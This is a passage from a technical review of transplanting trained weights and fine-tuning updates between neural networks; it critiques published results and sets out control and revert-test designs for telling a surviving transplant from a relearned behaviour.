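After training on recall, five of the eight heads in a network with STACK pretraining had an attention entropy near 0.8, and the other three were near 3.0. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to attention spread evenly over about two tokens and about twenty. Jiang and colleagues then copied three of the donor's heads at a time into new networks and trained them. The three heads that had become most selective preserved the benefit, while the three least selective gave no improvement over a random start. Selectivity alone doesn't explain the benefit, because recall remained much worse than with the donor's heads when they used a penalty to force three heads of an unpretrained network to an entropy of 0.8.

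### A good starting point or a surviving part

The controls are strong evidence that the arrangement of the donor's attention weights matters for recall. But they all change the weights before training and measure accuracy afterwards, and Jiang and colleagues state that every weight trains in every stage. The results therefore don't show whether the donor's functions survived training or its weights were only a good starting point. The same is true of the trained transplants of Yosinski and colleagues.

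Training could have moved the weights far enough for the second possibility. Before training, noise of 0.05 was enough to halve recall accuracy. At the learning rate used here, 0.001, AdamW can move a weight by about 0.001 per step, so 50 steps in a constant direction would move it by about 0.05, and training lasted 10,000 steps. Unlike noise, training moves weights in useful directions, so a large movement need not destroy the donor's function. But the weights may not keep the precise arrangement they started with.

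The recall task itself provides some evidence in the other direction. It requires the network to move a value from an earlier token to the last one, and only attention can do this, so the finished network must use attention for the lookup. The experiment with three heads also suggests continuity, because the heads that were selective after training were the ones whose original weights were worth copying. Showing that those heads perform the lookup, and that they use what the donor had learned to do it, would still require an intervention on the finished network.

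Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a Pythia model with 160 million weights on strings of brackets that must close but need not nest. They removed attention heads step by step to find the half that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the complete model on about 665 million tokens of web text. After this second training, they took the half of the heads that had mattered less for brackets and replaced each head's output with its average value.

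The model predicted text and judged grammar better with the half of its heads chosen for brackets than with a random half, and it did poorly with the opposite half. So the heads that had mattered for brackets still mattered disproportionately after training on text. The model did best with all its heads, so other heads had also become useful.

This is better evidence of a lasting role than a score after training, but it doesn't show whether the heads still perform the same function. Heads in some positions in a transformer may also matter more than others, whatever the network learned first. One could check this by keeping the same half of the heads in a model trained only on web text. If that half also beat random halves there, its importance would be little evidence that the brackets had an effect.

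Another of Hu and colleagues' results favours the starting-point reading for at least some of the benefit. Keeping only the bracket heads harmed judgements about word forms more than judgements about sentence structure, so word-form judgements seem to depend mostly on other heads. Yet the bracket training had improved word-form judgements too, apparently by helping the rest of the network learn functions that the bracket heads didn't perform.

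### The best part to copy depends on the new task

Jiang and colleagues repeated the partial transplants with GPT-2-small networks, then trained them on real text or program code. For Java code without comments, copying only the attention layers worked best. For natural language, copying only the MLPs worked best, the opposite of the pattern on recall. For data that mix language with code or mathematics, they found that copying the complete donor worked better overall. On web text, networks with a complete copy matched a network without procedural pretraining using 55 percent as much text, and those with only the MLPs copied used 42 percent as much.

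*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports a different result with another kind of cellular automaton. Replacing the donor's attention weights with random ones hurt later learning most, on both web text and code. Keeping the donor's MLP and normalisation weights made learning on web text worse. The paper also reports that pretraining on this automaton produced more induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. These heads would directly help with recall.

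*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested transfer to predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. For several rules, transplanting only the attention layers kept most of the benefit, but for a rule called SSP, neither the attention layers nor the MLPs alone reproduced it. With bracket rules, very long pretraining made transplanting the whole donor less useful, while its attention layers stayed useful, so the MLPs may become too specialised for the old task.

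These results apply to particular combinations of donor, copied part and new task, so they don't show that transferable structure is stored in one place. But the benefit can last through a lot of training. A complete copy with 1.3 billion weights still had a perplexity of 27.3 after training on 6.6 billion tokens of web text, compared with 28.8 for the control.

### Neural Organ Transplantation

Al-Zuraiqi had the more practical aim of saving a skill as a file of trained layers that others can insert into their own models. The method takes three middle layers from a language model, places them between frozen copies of the model's embedding and output layers, and trains them on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. The trained layers then replace three layers of a compatible recipient, which in most experiments seems to be the original model.

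In the version that Al-Zuraiqi recommends, called direct replacement, the transplanted layers and one neighbouring layer on each side then train for another three to five passes through the data. The other version adds a linear map, or bridge, before and after the transplant:

$$\psi(h) = hW + b, \qquad W = I,\ b = 0 \ \text{ at the start}$$

The bridges train alone for one pass, then together with the donor's layers for two more. They resemble the stitching layers of earlier sections, but here the donor's layers also change.

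All the comparisons of insertion depth were made after this recovery training. Al-Zuraiqi found that the transplant worked best near the bottom of the recipient, and one proposed explanation is that the donor's layers had learned to process raw embeddings. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores whether the layers already fitted better there before training or were just easier to repair.

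### Perplexities that cannot be right

The measure throughout is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A perplexity of 10 is as good as choosing evenly among ten possibilities each time. Al-Zuraiqi reports 1.00 for the best transplant in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and also for the best one in a model with 20 billion. Even allowing for rounding, this means giving the right token a probability of at least 99.5 percent on average.

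No language model can score 1.00 on Wikipedia text it has never seen, because writers have real choices about the next word. Al-Zuraiqi states that the scores come from held-out text, but some of that text may have entered the training data, or an error may have given the inserted layers access to the token they had to predict. In either case, the score can't measure what the donor's layers contributed.

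Two comparisons on GPT-2, both with 1,000 training passages, also contradict each other. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals frozen.

| Method | Perplexity in the main comparison | Perplexity in the comparison of computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 17.33 | 27.99 |
| LoRA | 668.40 | 38.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1352.05 | 35.50 |
| No training | 697.76 | not reported |

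In the main comparison, training the whole model nearly doubled its perplexity. Al-Zuraiqi attributes this to severe overfitting on a small dataset. But full fine-tuning reached a perplexity of 35.50 with the same number of passages in the other comparison, so the small dataset can't be the whole explanation. The untouched model's perplexity is suspicious too, because GPT-2 normally scores in the tens on Wikipedia text. The advantage over LoRA is about 39-fold in one comparison and 1.4-fold in the other.

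The test on text from a different domain has similar problems. With the 20-billion-parameter model, the transplant had a perplexity of 11,932 on the kind of text it had trained on and 1,879 on other text. Al-Zuraiqi presents this as an 84 percent improvement and suggests that large models benefit from a regularising effect. A perplexity of 11,932 on familiar text more likely means that the model broke down or the evaluation was faulty.

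### No control with equal training

None of the comparison methods trains the recipient's own layers in the same way. A control that does would be easy to run, because the donor's layers start as a copy of layers from the same kind of model. In an intact GPT-2, it would train the five layers that are trained after direct replacement (about 28.5 percent of the weights) and freeze the rest. Training would make eight to ten passes over the same passages, as many as the donor's separate training and the recovery training combined.

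If this network reached a perplexity of about 28, the separate training and the transplant would have added nothing. Full fine-tuning trains many more weights and LoRA far fewer, so neither can replace this comparison. Without it, relearning during recovery could explain the whole improvement. Recovery training also needs text, which weakens the claim that people can use a donor file without training data.

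Al-Zuraiqi also tested transfer by saving the trained layers, reloading them and comparing perplexities. GPT-2's perplexity was 17.33 both times. This confirms that the file preserves the weights, but it doesn't show whether the layers carry a useful skill into another model.

### How far the bridges moved

Al-Zuraiqi measured how far the bridges had moved from the identity map by taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W - I$. On GPT-2, this distance grew with the number of training passages.

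| Training passages | Distance of the bridges from the identity | Perplexity with bridges | Perplexity with direct replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.79 | 41.48 | 31.30 |
| 500 | 8.53 | 37.85 | 27.52 |
| 1,000 | 10.81 | 38.68 | 27.99 |
| 2,000 | 13.70 | 40.22 | 29.12 |

GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, and the identity matrix of that dimension has a size of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so the distance rose from about 17 percent of that size to about 49 percent. Al-Zuraiqi concludes that the donor's layers learned features specific to the new domain and moved away from the recipient's internal code, so the bridges had to compensate more.

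A simpler explanation is that the bridges trained for longer. The stated settings imply a fixed number of epochs, so training on 2,000 passages takes twenty times as many steps as training on 100. The maps that Balogh and Jelasity trained between image networks also drifted, even when they joined a layer to itself and had nothing to correct. The bridge measurements compare datasets of different sizes at the end of training, so they don't track one bridge over time either. Perplexity rose slightly between 500 and 2,000 passages, so the larger movement didn't coincide with better predictions.

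One could separate the two explanations by putting bridges around the recipient's own unmodified layers and training them for the same number of steps. The identity map already fits there, so any movement would come from the adaptation. Varying the number of passages with the number of steps fixed would also help.

### How much weight the preprint can bear

The preprint is useful as a description of a procedure, and others can check it because its code is public. Its perplexities should not count as evidence that transplanted layers carry a skill into a recipient, because some are impossible, others contradict each other, and the necessary control is missing. The number of repetitions is also unclear, since the main text gives a single random seed for all experiments while the appendix mentions three.

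The comparison between direct replacement and bridges is somewhat more credible, since both versions come from the same test and the gap is similar at every dataset size. But direct replacement trains 28.5 percent of the weights, compared with 18 percent for the bridged version. It may score better only because two additional complete layers could be trained on the new text.

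## Aligning the donor's weights first instead of training afterwards

Instead of training the recipient after a transplant, experimenters can transform the donor's weights to fit the recipient, copy them in, and measure immediately. This removes at least some of the interface mismatch, and the recipient can't relearn the behaviour through further training. But experimenters still have to find the right transformation, and some methods use the task's answers to find it.

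### Two neurons in the opposite order

Suppose that a donor has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons. The first responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, and the output adds them with weights 3 and 1:

$$f(x) = 3\max(x, 0) + 1\max(-x, 0)$$

The recipient computes the same function with its neurons in the opposite order, so its output weights are (1, 3). Both networks give 6 for the input 2, and 2 for the input −2.

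Fine-tuning then raises the donor's first output weight from 3 to 5, so the fine-tuning update (the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones) is (2, 0). The table shows the result of adding this update to the recipient.

| Network | Output weights | Output for 2 | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned donor | (5, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| Recipient | (1, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| Recipient plus the update as it is | (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
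| Recipient plus the reordered update (0, 2) | (1, 5) | 10 | 2 |

The plain copy leaves the response to 2 unchanged and spoils the response to −2, although the update was exactly what the recipient needed.

The same freedom exists in every hidden layer. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of a list, then replacing

$$W_\ell \to P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell \to P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1} \to W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

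reorders the neurons of layer $\ell$ and leaves the network's output unchanged. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. Ten neurons already have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and two networks with different random starts have no reason to end up with the same one.

### Re-basing an update onto a new release

People who have fine-tuned a model often want to keep their fine-tuning when its developer releases a new version. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) try to transfer the weight changes from fine-tuning to the new model by reordering them, which they call re-basing. Their method, TransFusion, compares only the weights of the two base models and uses no data.

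For the MLP blocks, TransFusion looks for the order of the donor's neurons that makes their weights most similar to the recipient's. Reordering one layer changes the best order for the next, and finding an exact solution for all layers together is computationally infeasible. TransFusion therefore solves one layer at a time and repeats the process until the orders stop changing.

Attention needs more care, because moving neurons from one head to another would change what the block computes. TransFusion first pairs whole heads. It compares the singular values of the query, key and value matrices for every donor head and recipient head, then chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, and they don't depend on the order of the neurons. After pairing the heads, TransFusion reorders the neurons within each pair. It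 also keeps the same neuron order in both terms of every addition to the residual stream.

Rinaldi and colleagues tested this on two versions of CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions. The versions share an architecture but were trained on different sets of pictures. The table gives the recipient's accuracy in percent and the change in points from adding the donor's update at full strength.

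| Task | Recipient alone | Update copied as it is | Update reordered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 49.02 | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| DTD (textures) | 47.50 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.42 | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.97 | −22.00 | +3.64 |

The plain EuroSAT update also lowered the recipient's score on an unrelated set of images by 16 points, while the reordered update lowered it by 0.06. On four text tasks, the reordered updates raised scores by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

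These gains can't come from relearning, because neither the recipient nor the alignment used any task data. But they are small. The fine-tuned donors scored well above 95 percent on every task except DTD, so the reordered update closed at most 11 percent of the gap on EuroSAT, 7 percent on SVHN and 2 percent on GTSRB. We can't tell from this whether the rest of the update is useless to the recipient or whether reordering is too simple a correction because the two models differ by more than the order of their neurons.

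Permutation symmetry provides a check on an alignment method, since a correctly reordered donor must behave exactly like the original. Rinaldi and colleagues report that two earlier re-basing methods failed this check on transformers and that TransFusion passed it.

Training one scaling factor per layer on ten labelled pictures per class raised the plain EuroSAT update from 7.6 points below the recipient to 7.9 above it, and cut the advantage of reordering from 12.6 points to 2.1. On SVHN, the advantage of reordering stayed at about 26 points. Training even a few scaling factors can therefore hide most of a misfit on one task and very little on another.

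### Rotating the update to match activations

Reordering can't help when the recipient spreads over several neurons what the donor represents with one, or when the networks have different widths. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, use rotations instead. Their method, Theseus, runs both base models on the same pictures and finds, for the input and output of each weight matrix, the rotation $R$ that brings the donor's activations $H_D$ closest to the recipient's $H_R$:

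$$\min_R \|H_D R - H_R\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad RR^\top = I$$

The solution comes from a standard matrix decomposition and needs no gradient training. If $\tau$ is the donor's update for the matrix, the recipient receives

$$R_{\text{out}}^\top\, \tau\, R_{\text{in}}$$

The fit resembles activation matching in stitching, but the rotations only transform the update and add no layer to the network. The condition on $R$ also keeps $R$ from enlarging the update. Fits without that condition often did harm when there were few images.

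Using 32 unlabelled pictures from each task, Theseus applied rotations to transfer updates from one CLIP model to a wider one, which raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points over eight tasks. With 160 pictures the gain was 7.9 points, while fine-tuning the recipient itself added 31.6. As a control, Rinaldi and colleagues sent a random update through the same rotations, and it added only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the rotations alone evidently don't explain the gain.

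The random sham update may have disturbed the recipient less than the real update did. The experimenters chose each update's strength by its accuracy on labelled validation pictures, so they could have shrunk a harmful random update almost to nothing. But Theseus seems to work without this search. In a comparison between CLIP models of equal size, it averaged 71.2 percent at full strength, while the untouched recipient scored about 60.

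The search can also make an unaligned copy look harmless. At the chosen strength, an unaligned copy between those two models raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested the same pair in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* and found a loss of 8 points, probably because they added the update at full strength.

Rinaldi and colleagues also fine-tuned the aligned network in the ordinary way. After 50 steps it was as accurate as the plain recipient after 150, but with longer training all the networks performed about equally well.

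### When the alignment uses the answers

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, use labelled examples to decide which parts of an update to copy. Their method, GradFix, computes the gradient $g$ of the recipient's error on those examples. It keeps the donor's change to weight $i$ only if that change points in the direction that would reduce the error:

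$$\text{sign}(\tau_i) = \text{sign}(-g_i)$$

Like the fitted masks of Panigrahi and colleagues, GradFix is a form of adaptation, so it needs a control that learns from the same examples. Fine-tuning is that control. With one labelled picture per class, the recipient averaged 54.4 percent on five tasks without the update, 59.9 after fine-tuning on those pictures and 64.5 with GradFix. Random signs gave 54.5. With five pictures per class, GradFix's lead over fine-tuning shrank from 4.6 points to 2.6, so the donor's update seems to matter less as the recipient gets more examples of its own.

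Another of their tests casts doubt on whether even this lead comes from what the donor learned. In "sign forcing", they kept the size of each of the donor's weight changes but took its sign from the recipient's gradient. This scored 64.2 percent, almost the same as GradFix. The donor's signs therefore added at most 0.3 points, though one would expect them to carry most of the donor's skill. The sizes may still indicate which weights matter for the task. Shuffling them within each layer while keeping the gradient's signs would test this.

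Son and colleagues go further in their own method, BiCo. They start from the fact that plain gradient descent builds an update out of products of two quantities, the activations $x_t$ entering a layer and the gradients $g_t$ of the error at its output:

$$\tau = -\sum_t \eta_t\, g_t^\top x_t$$

They therefore fit the input rotation to activations, as Theseus does, and the output rotation to gradients, which require labels. The table compares the methods in their test, which moves updates between CLIP models of equal size. Gains are in points, averaged over eight tasks.

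| Method | Task data used for alignment | Gain, 1 example per class | Gain, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | None | −8.0 | same |
| TransFusion | None | +1.6 | same |
| Theseus | Pictures | +5.4 | +6.7 |
| GradFix | Pictures and labels | +8.0 | +8.6 |
| BiCo | Pictures and labels | +13.3 | +17.8 |

Fine-tuning the recipient on the complete training sets added 30.7 points.

The methods that use more task information score higher. Labels may help them align the donor's update with the recipient, in which case TransFusion's low score mostly reflects poor alignment. The recipient may also learn part of the task from the labels through the choice of rotation. These models have a width of 768, so a rotation has about 295,000 adjustable parameters, and BiCo fits two rotations for each weight matrix. Fitting only the input-side rotation, without labels, left the recipient about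 a point below its original score.

BiCo is the best choice in the table for engineers who only want a better classifier, because the source of the gain doesn't matter to them. The smaller gain from Theseus is easier to interpret for someone who wants to know what the donor's weights contain. Interpreting BiCo's gain would require two more controls: a recipient fine-tuned on the same few examples, and an update from an unrelated task sent through the same rotations.

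### Alignment before or after transfer between sizes

*Neural Incompatibility* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared alignment before a transfer with fine-tuning after it. The donor was the chat version of Llama-2 with 13 billion weights, and the recipient was the version with 7 billion. The donor has more layers than the recipient (40 versus 32), and its layers are wider, so the researchers first had to choose which neurons to transfer.

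The "post-align" procedure puts the extracted weights into LoRA, a small trainable addition, and subtracts the same amount from the frozen weights. By design, this leaves the recipient's behaviour unchanged at the start. Any improvement appears only with training, so the fair comparison is with LoRA trained from an ordinary random initialisation.

In the "pre-align" procedure, called LaTen, a small network learns to convert the donor's neurons to the recipient's dimensions. The experimenters then add the converted weights to the recipient and measure the result without training the recipient. But they train the converter by reducing the recipient's error on up to 80 task examples, so pre-aligning also adapts the combined network to the task.

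The benchmarks test general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Scores are percentages.

| Network | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, 7 billion weights | 44.20 | 16.07 | 14.05 | 17.80 |
| Donor, 13 billion weights | 52.90 | 20.55 | 18.75 | 19.20 |
| Unaligned transfer, no training | 38.50 | 7.28 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Aligned first, under 100 examples | 44.40 | 20.47 | 14.63 | 18.20 |
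| Fine-tuned after, under 100 examples | 44.20 | 14.78 | 14.63 | 18.60 |
| Random LoRA start, under 100 examples | 44.20 | 16.35 | 14.02 | 18.20 |
| Fine-tuned after, 1,000 examples | 49.60 | 28.23 | 15.44 | 20.60 |
| Random LoRA start, 1,000 examples | 49.73 | 26.51 | 14.22 | 15.60 |
| LoRA start from the recipient's own weights, 1,000 examples | 49.77 | 29.32 | 16.26 | 21.40 |

Neither procedure worked consistently. Aligning the weights first brought a clear gain only on GSM8K. The gain was one more solved problem out of 164 on HumanEval and two out of 500 on MBPP. Tan and colleagues add that they found the best version of the converter through repeated experiments, so its selection may have been partly luck. With fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the donor's weights beat a random start on three of the four benchmarks. However, a start built from the recipient's own weights did better on all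 four, so the advantage over a random start is not evidence that the donor's knowledge was transferred.

They then tried donors that were much better at programming. One of them, WizardCoder, solves 56.7 percent of the HumanEval problems. With this donor, the recipient scored 14.0 percent with alignment first and 15.0 percent with fine-tuning afterwards, both slightly less than with the ordinary donor. If the transferred weights carried programming skill, a donor that solves three times as many problems should have helped more. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study that the gains have little to do with what the donor has learned.

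Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to "neural incompatibility" between models of different sizes, but their subtitle overstates the gap by calling it unbridgeable. Theseus improved T5-Large by transferring fine-tuning updates from T5-3B, a larger language model. With a simple classifier trained on 20 batches of text, accuracy rose from 57.9 to 79.9 percent. The gain was only 3.9 points with 100 batches, and 3 to 6 points in Son and colleagues' own test of Theseus. Theseus transfers the change that fine-tuning made, while Tan and colleagues transferred neurons from the larger model, whose weights also encode much that is unrelated to the task.

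### Copying an update between versions, then training

Closely related models may need no alignment. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the base version of Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.6 to 79.8 percent, and the score for following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3, higher than the 80.5 of Llama 3.1's own instruction-tuned version.

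Lin and colleagues also copied the newer update into the older model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3.0 and 3.1 base models score 17.3 and 19.3 percent, and their instruction-tuned versions score 28.8 and 50.3. The new model with the old update scored 29.9, and the old model with the new update scored 44.7, so the score depends mainly on which update the model received. Because the transfer used no task data or training, this is good evidence that the updates themselves account for much of the difference.

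They then studied when such copies fail, using five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics examples and added its update to the other checkpoints. The table shows the last checkpoint's GSM8K accuracy right after the copy and then after fine-tuning on those examples.

| Update added to the last checkpoint | Right after the copy | After further fine-tuning |
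|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| From step 300,000 of the main training | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| From step 600,000 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| From the end of the main training | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| From midway through the final stage | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Before further training, the updates' scores differ by almost 60 points, and two of the updates badly damage the model. After further training, the scores differ by only 1.6 points, and the update that worked best at first has the lowest score. With about 1,300 test questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, so the final ranking means little and can't be used to tell which updates fitted the recipient before the training.

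Neuron order probably did not cause the early failures, because all five checkpoints come from one training run. Lin and colleagues found that updates transfer best between models in the same low-error basin, like the networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained from one donor. Reordering the neurons would probably not have made the older updates work, although a rotation fitted to activations might have.

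After fine-tuning, every network with a copied update scored 1.7 to 3.3 points above the control. Lin and colleagues conclude that a transferred update is a better starting point, and it also sped up training. But each update already came from training on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, so these networks benefited from that data twice and the control only once. Fine-tuning the last checkpoint for twice as long would show how much of the lead comes from the extra training.

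## Telling a surviving transplant from a relearned behaviour

After further training, Lin and colleagues' good and bad transplants scored nearly the same. Such scores can't show whether a transplant survived or the recipient relearned the behaviour. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs control networks given the same training, scores from several points during that training, and a test of whether the final behaviour still depends on the transplant.

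### Four networks with the same training

Suppose that experimenters copy one layer from a donor into a recipient and then train the combined network. They need four networks, which differ at the start only in the weights of that layer:

- The real transplant has the donor's weights there.
- The untouched recipient keeps its own weights.
- The same-task copy has weights from another network that learned the recipient's ordinary task but never the behaviour in question.
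- The sham transplant has weights that disturb the recipient about as much as the donor's do but carry nothing that the donor learned.

All four then train on the same examples in the same order, with the same learning rate and the same layers frozen. If the real transplant gets a stitching layer, the other three need one too, because Smith and colleagues showed that a trained map can make even noise work in a classifier.

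The effect after adaptation is still the transplant's score minus a control's after the same training, $E_C(t) = B_T(t) - B_C(t)$, but the control $C$ can now be any of three networks. If it is the untouched recipient, $E_C(0)$ is the immediate effect, and later values include any damage at the join. Using the sham instead removes most of that damage. Using the same-task copy isolates what this donor learned that another well-trained network didn't. With this last control, Yosinski and colleagues found in their ImageNet experiment that much of an apparent misfit between tasks was co-adaptation.

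In an invented example, a recipient answers 10 percent of a set of questions correctly before the transplant, 15 percent immediately after it, and 80 percent after 5,000 training steps. Most of this 70-point gain comes from the training, since the untouched recipient reaches 78 percent with the same training. The transplant's effect is therefore 5 points at first and 2 points at the end. The table adds the other controls and a measurement in between.

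| Network (invented scores, in percent) | Right after the copy | After 200 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real transplant | 15 | 55 | 80 |
| Untouched recipient | 10 | 35 | 78 |
| Same-task copy | 8 | 34 | 78 |
| Sham transplant | 4 | 25 | 77 |

After 200 steps, the real transplant was 20 points ahead of the untouched recipient. Its main effect was to speed up learning, which the first and last scores alone would not have shown. The lead later fell to 2 points, but the untouched recipient may have caught up without the transplant losing its function.

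The sham started 6 points below the untouched recipient. If the real transplant did the same damage, the donor's weights contributed about 11 points at the start instead of 5.

The final difference of 2 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions per test and independent errors, its standard error is about 1.8 points. Training runs also vary, so each of the four networks needs to be trained with several random seeds.

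### The optimiser can carry the donor's influence

Identical training also requires matching the optimiser's state. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients, called the first moment, and uses it to compute the next update. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this average can carry a trait from one network to another.

Xu trained some copies of a small Qwen language model on number lists from a model that favoured owls, and others on lists from a neutral model. Xu then stopped training and copied parts of the training state from the owl-trained network into the neutral one. Copying only the optimizer's first moment changed no weights, so the neutral network initially gave exactly the same outputs as before. During later training without the owl lists, the weights and activations of the networks with and without the transplant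 gradually diverged. Copying the weights together with the first moment reproduced nearly all of the later difference, while copying the weights alone did not.

A donor can have an effect after adaptation even when its immediate effect is exactly zero. In a weight transplant, the four networks should all start with a fresh optimiser or all start with the same stored averages. Otherwise, some of the difference between them may come from the optimiser.

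Xu also showed that the effect depends on the later training data. Xu put the same stored difference through three kinds of further training, each with its own neutral control. The effect on the model's preference for the owl answer, measured in log-likelihood, averaged −0.658 in one, +0.008 in another and +0.658 in the third. Xu had designed these three to push in different directions, but the sign also varied when the later data came in random order. Of 42 such runs, 29 gave a positive effect and 13 a negative one.

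These continuations ran for only eight training steps, so they don't show how long such effects last. They do give a reason to repeat a transplant experiment with more than one adaptation dataset, because the donor's weights may still matter on one dataset even if the effect disappears on another.

### What the sham has to match

A sham usually consists of random changes of the same size as the real ones. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), which copies activations instead of weights, compares every real intervention with 32 random ones of exactly the same size. If the random ones also produce the effect, its cause is the size of the disturbance. The paper also includes one intervention that transfers the wrong operation, to check that the content matters, and four that should change nothing, to catch errors in the copying procedure.

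All of these have counterparts in weight transplants. A random weight change or a shuffled copy of the donor's change serves as the sham. Transplanting a layer from a donor with some other behaviour tests whether the layer's content matters. Copying the recipient's own layer onto itself should change nothing. Parra made a similar check, confirming that transplanting zero layers left all the recipient's weights unchanged.

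A random change of the same size as the transplant may not do the same damage. In the procedural-data experiments, networks that began with large random noise in their weights learned to sort much worse than those with shuffled weights. A better sham would also raise the recipient's general error, such as its error in predicting ordinary text, by as much as the real transplant does. Experimenters can adjust the strength of the random change until the increases in error match.

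*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* is a useful example because it includes both a sham and an untouched network. This 2026 paper studies wiring rather than weights, in a simulated network based on an animal's neural connections. The experimenters added shortcuts from smell neurons to descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. The sham rewired the same connections without creating a shortcut.

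The network with the most shortcuts scored 0.60 higher on fitness than its sham. That sham scored within 0.01 of the unchanged network, so rewiring alone had almost no effect. The lead over the sham grew steadily with the number of shortcuts, starting from 0.16 at the lowest dose, which would be unlikely if the effect came from one lucky change. In a weight transplant, one could vary the dose by copying a larger or smaller fraction of the difference between donor and recipient.

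### Putting the recipient's weights back

The control networks show whether the donor made a difference, but not where the behaviour is located after training. To test that, experimenters can put the recipient's original weights back in the transplanted place and measure the behaviour again, which is called a revert test. Reverting right after the transplant restores the untouched recipient exactly, so any transplanted behaviour that survives a later revert must depend on other weights that changed during training.

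The main weakness of this test is that it also breaks the adapted join. In Al-Zuraiqi's method, for example, the layers on either side of the transplant train with it. They learn to work with the donor's layers, and the recipient's original layers may no longer fit between them. The behaviour could then disappear because the whole network works badly, even if the transplant played no part in the behaviour.

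The sham provides a comparison, because its neighbouring layers have also adapted to foreign weights. If $B^{\text{rev}}(t)$ is the score after the revert, the drop that is specific to the donor is

$$\big[B_T(t) - B_T^{\text{rev}}(t)\big] - \big[B_S(t) - B_S^{\text{rev}}(t)\big]$$

where $S$ stands for the sham. In the invented example, suppose that the revert lowers the real transplant's score from 80 to 40 percent and the sham's from 77 to 47. The drops are 40 and 30 points, so only 10 points are specific to the donor.

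The smell experiment shows how much this can matter. Blocking the sense of smell cost the network with shortcuts 1.18 in fitness, but it also cost the sham 0.35. The difference of 0.83 is a better estimate of how much the network relied on the shortcuts. (This was a block on the input and not a revert, but the comparison works in the same way.)

The test can't tell a surviving transplant from a relearned behaviour if only the transplanted weights were trainable. Reverting them then always restores the original recipient, whether the donor's function survived or training replaced it with a new one.

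No published transplant experiment with further training seems to include a revert test. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar exchange, with no training afterwards, between a Llama model and a version of it specialised in medicine. Copying six layers from the medical model into the ordinary one raised its accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2 to 69.6 percent, about two-thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0. Copying the ordinary model's six layers into the medical one did not cause the expected drop in its score, which was 73.8 percent, a change well within the margin of error.

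The six layers carried medical skill, but the medical model did not depend on them. The same could happen after a transplant if the rest of the recipient learns the behaviour while the donor's layer retains it. Reverting that layer would then leave the behaviour intact, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that training had removed the behaviour from the transplanted layer.

One can test this by putting the adapted layer into a fresh copy of the original recipient. If the behaviour appears there, but not with the sham's adapted layer, the transplant still carries it. A failure would be less informative, because the layer may have adapted to changes in neighbouring layers that the fresh recipient doesn't have.

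### Which results point to which outcome

The table combines these tests. "Controls" means the untouched recipient, the same-task copy and the sham. "Extra drop" means how much larger the drop in the revert test is than the sham's drop.

| Immediate effect | Real transplant after training | Controls after training | Extra drop | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | High | Low | Large | Kept |
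| Clear | Low | Low | None | Overwritten, or present but unused |
| Clear | High | Low | Small | Absorbed |
| None | High | High | Small | Relearned |
| Clear | High | High | Small | Absorbed or relearned |
| Clear | High | High | Large | Kept, but training alone would also have produced the behaviour |
| None | High | Low | Large | Repaired join, or a new function built from the donor's weights |
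| None | Low | Low | None | Nothing to transfer, or a mismatch that training never repaired |

The first, third and fourth rows are the clearest. The second leaves some doubt because a behaviour can disappear while the donor's weights still encode it. This happened in the small model with a shared weight, where the untrained behaviour weakened although its own weight hadn't changed. Copying the adapted layer into a fresh recipient could reveal a function that the trained network no longer uses.

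If every network ends with a high score and the revert makes little difference, earlier measurements may separate absorption from relearning. Suppose that after 200 steps the controls still score low, but the network with the real transplant already keeps its high score after a revert. Its other layers must have learned the behaviour sooner than they would have without the donor, which suggests absorption. If the controls learn just as fast, it can be impossible to tell absorption from relearning.

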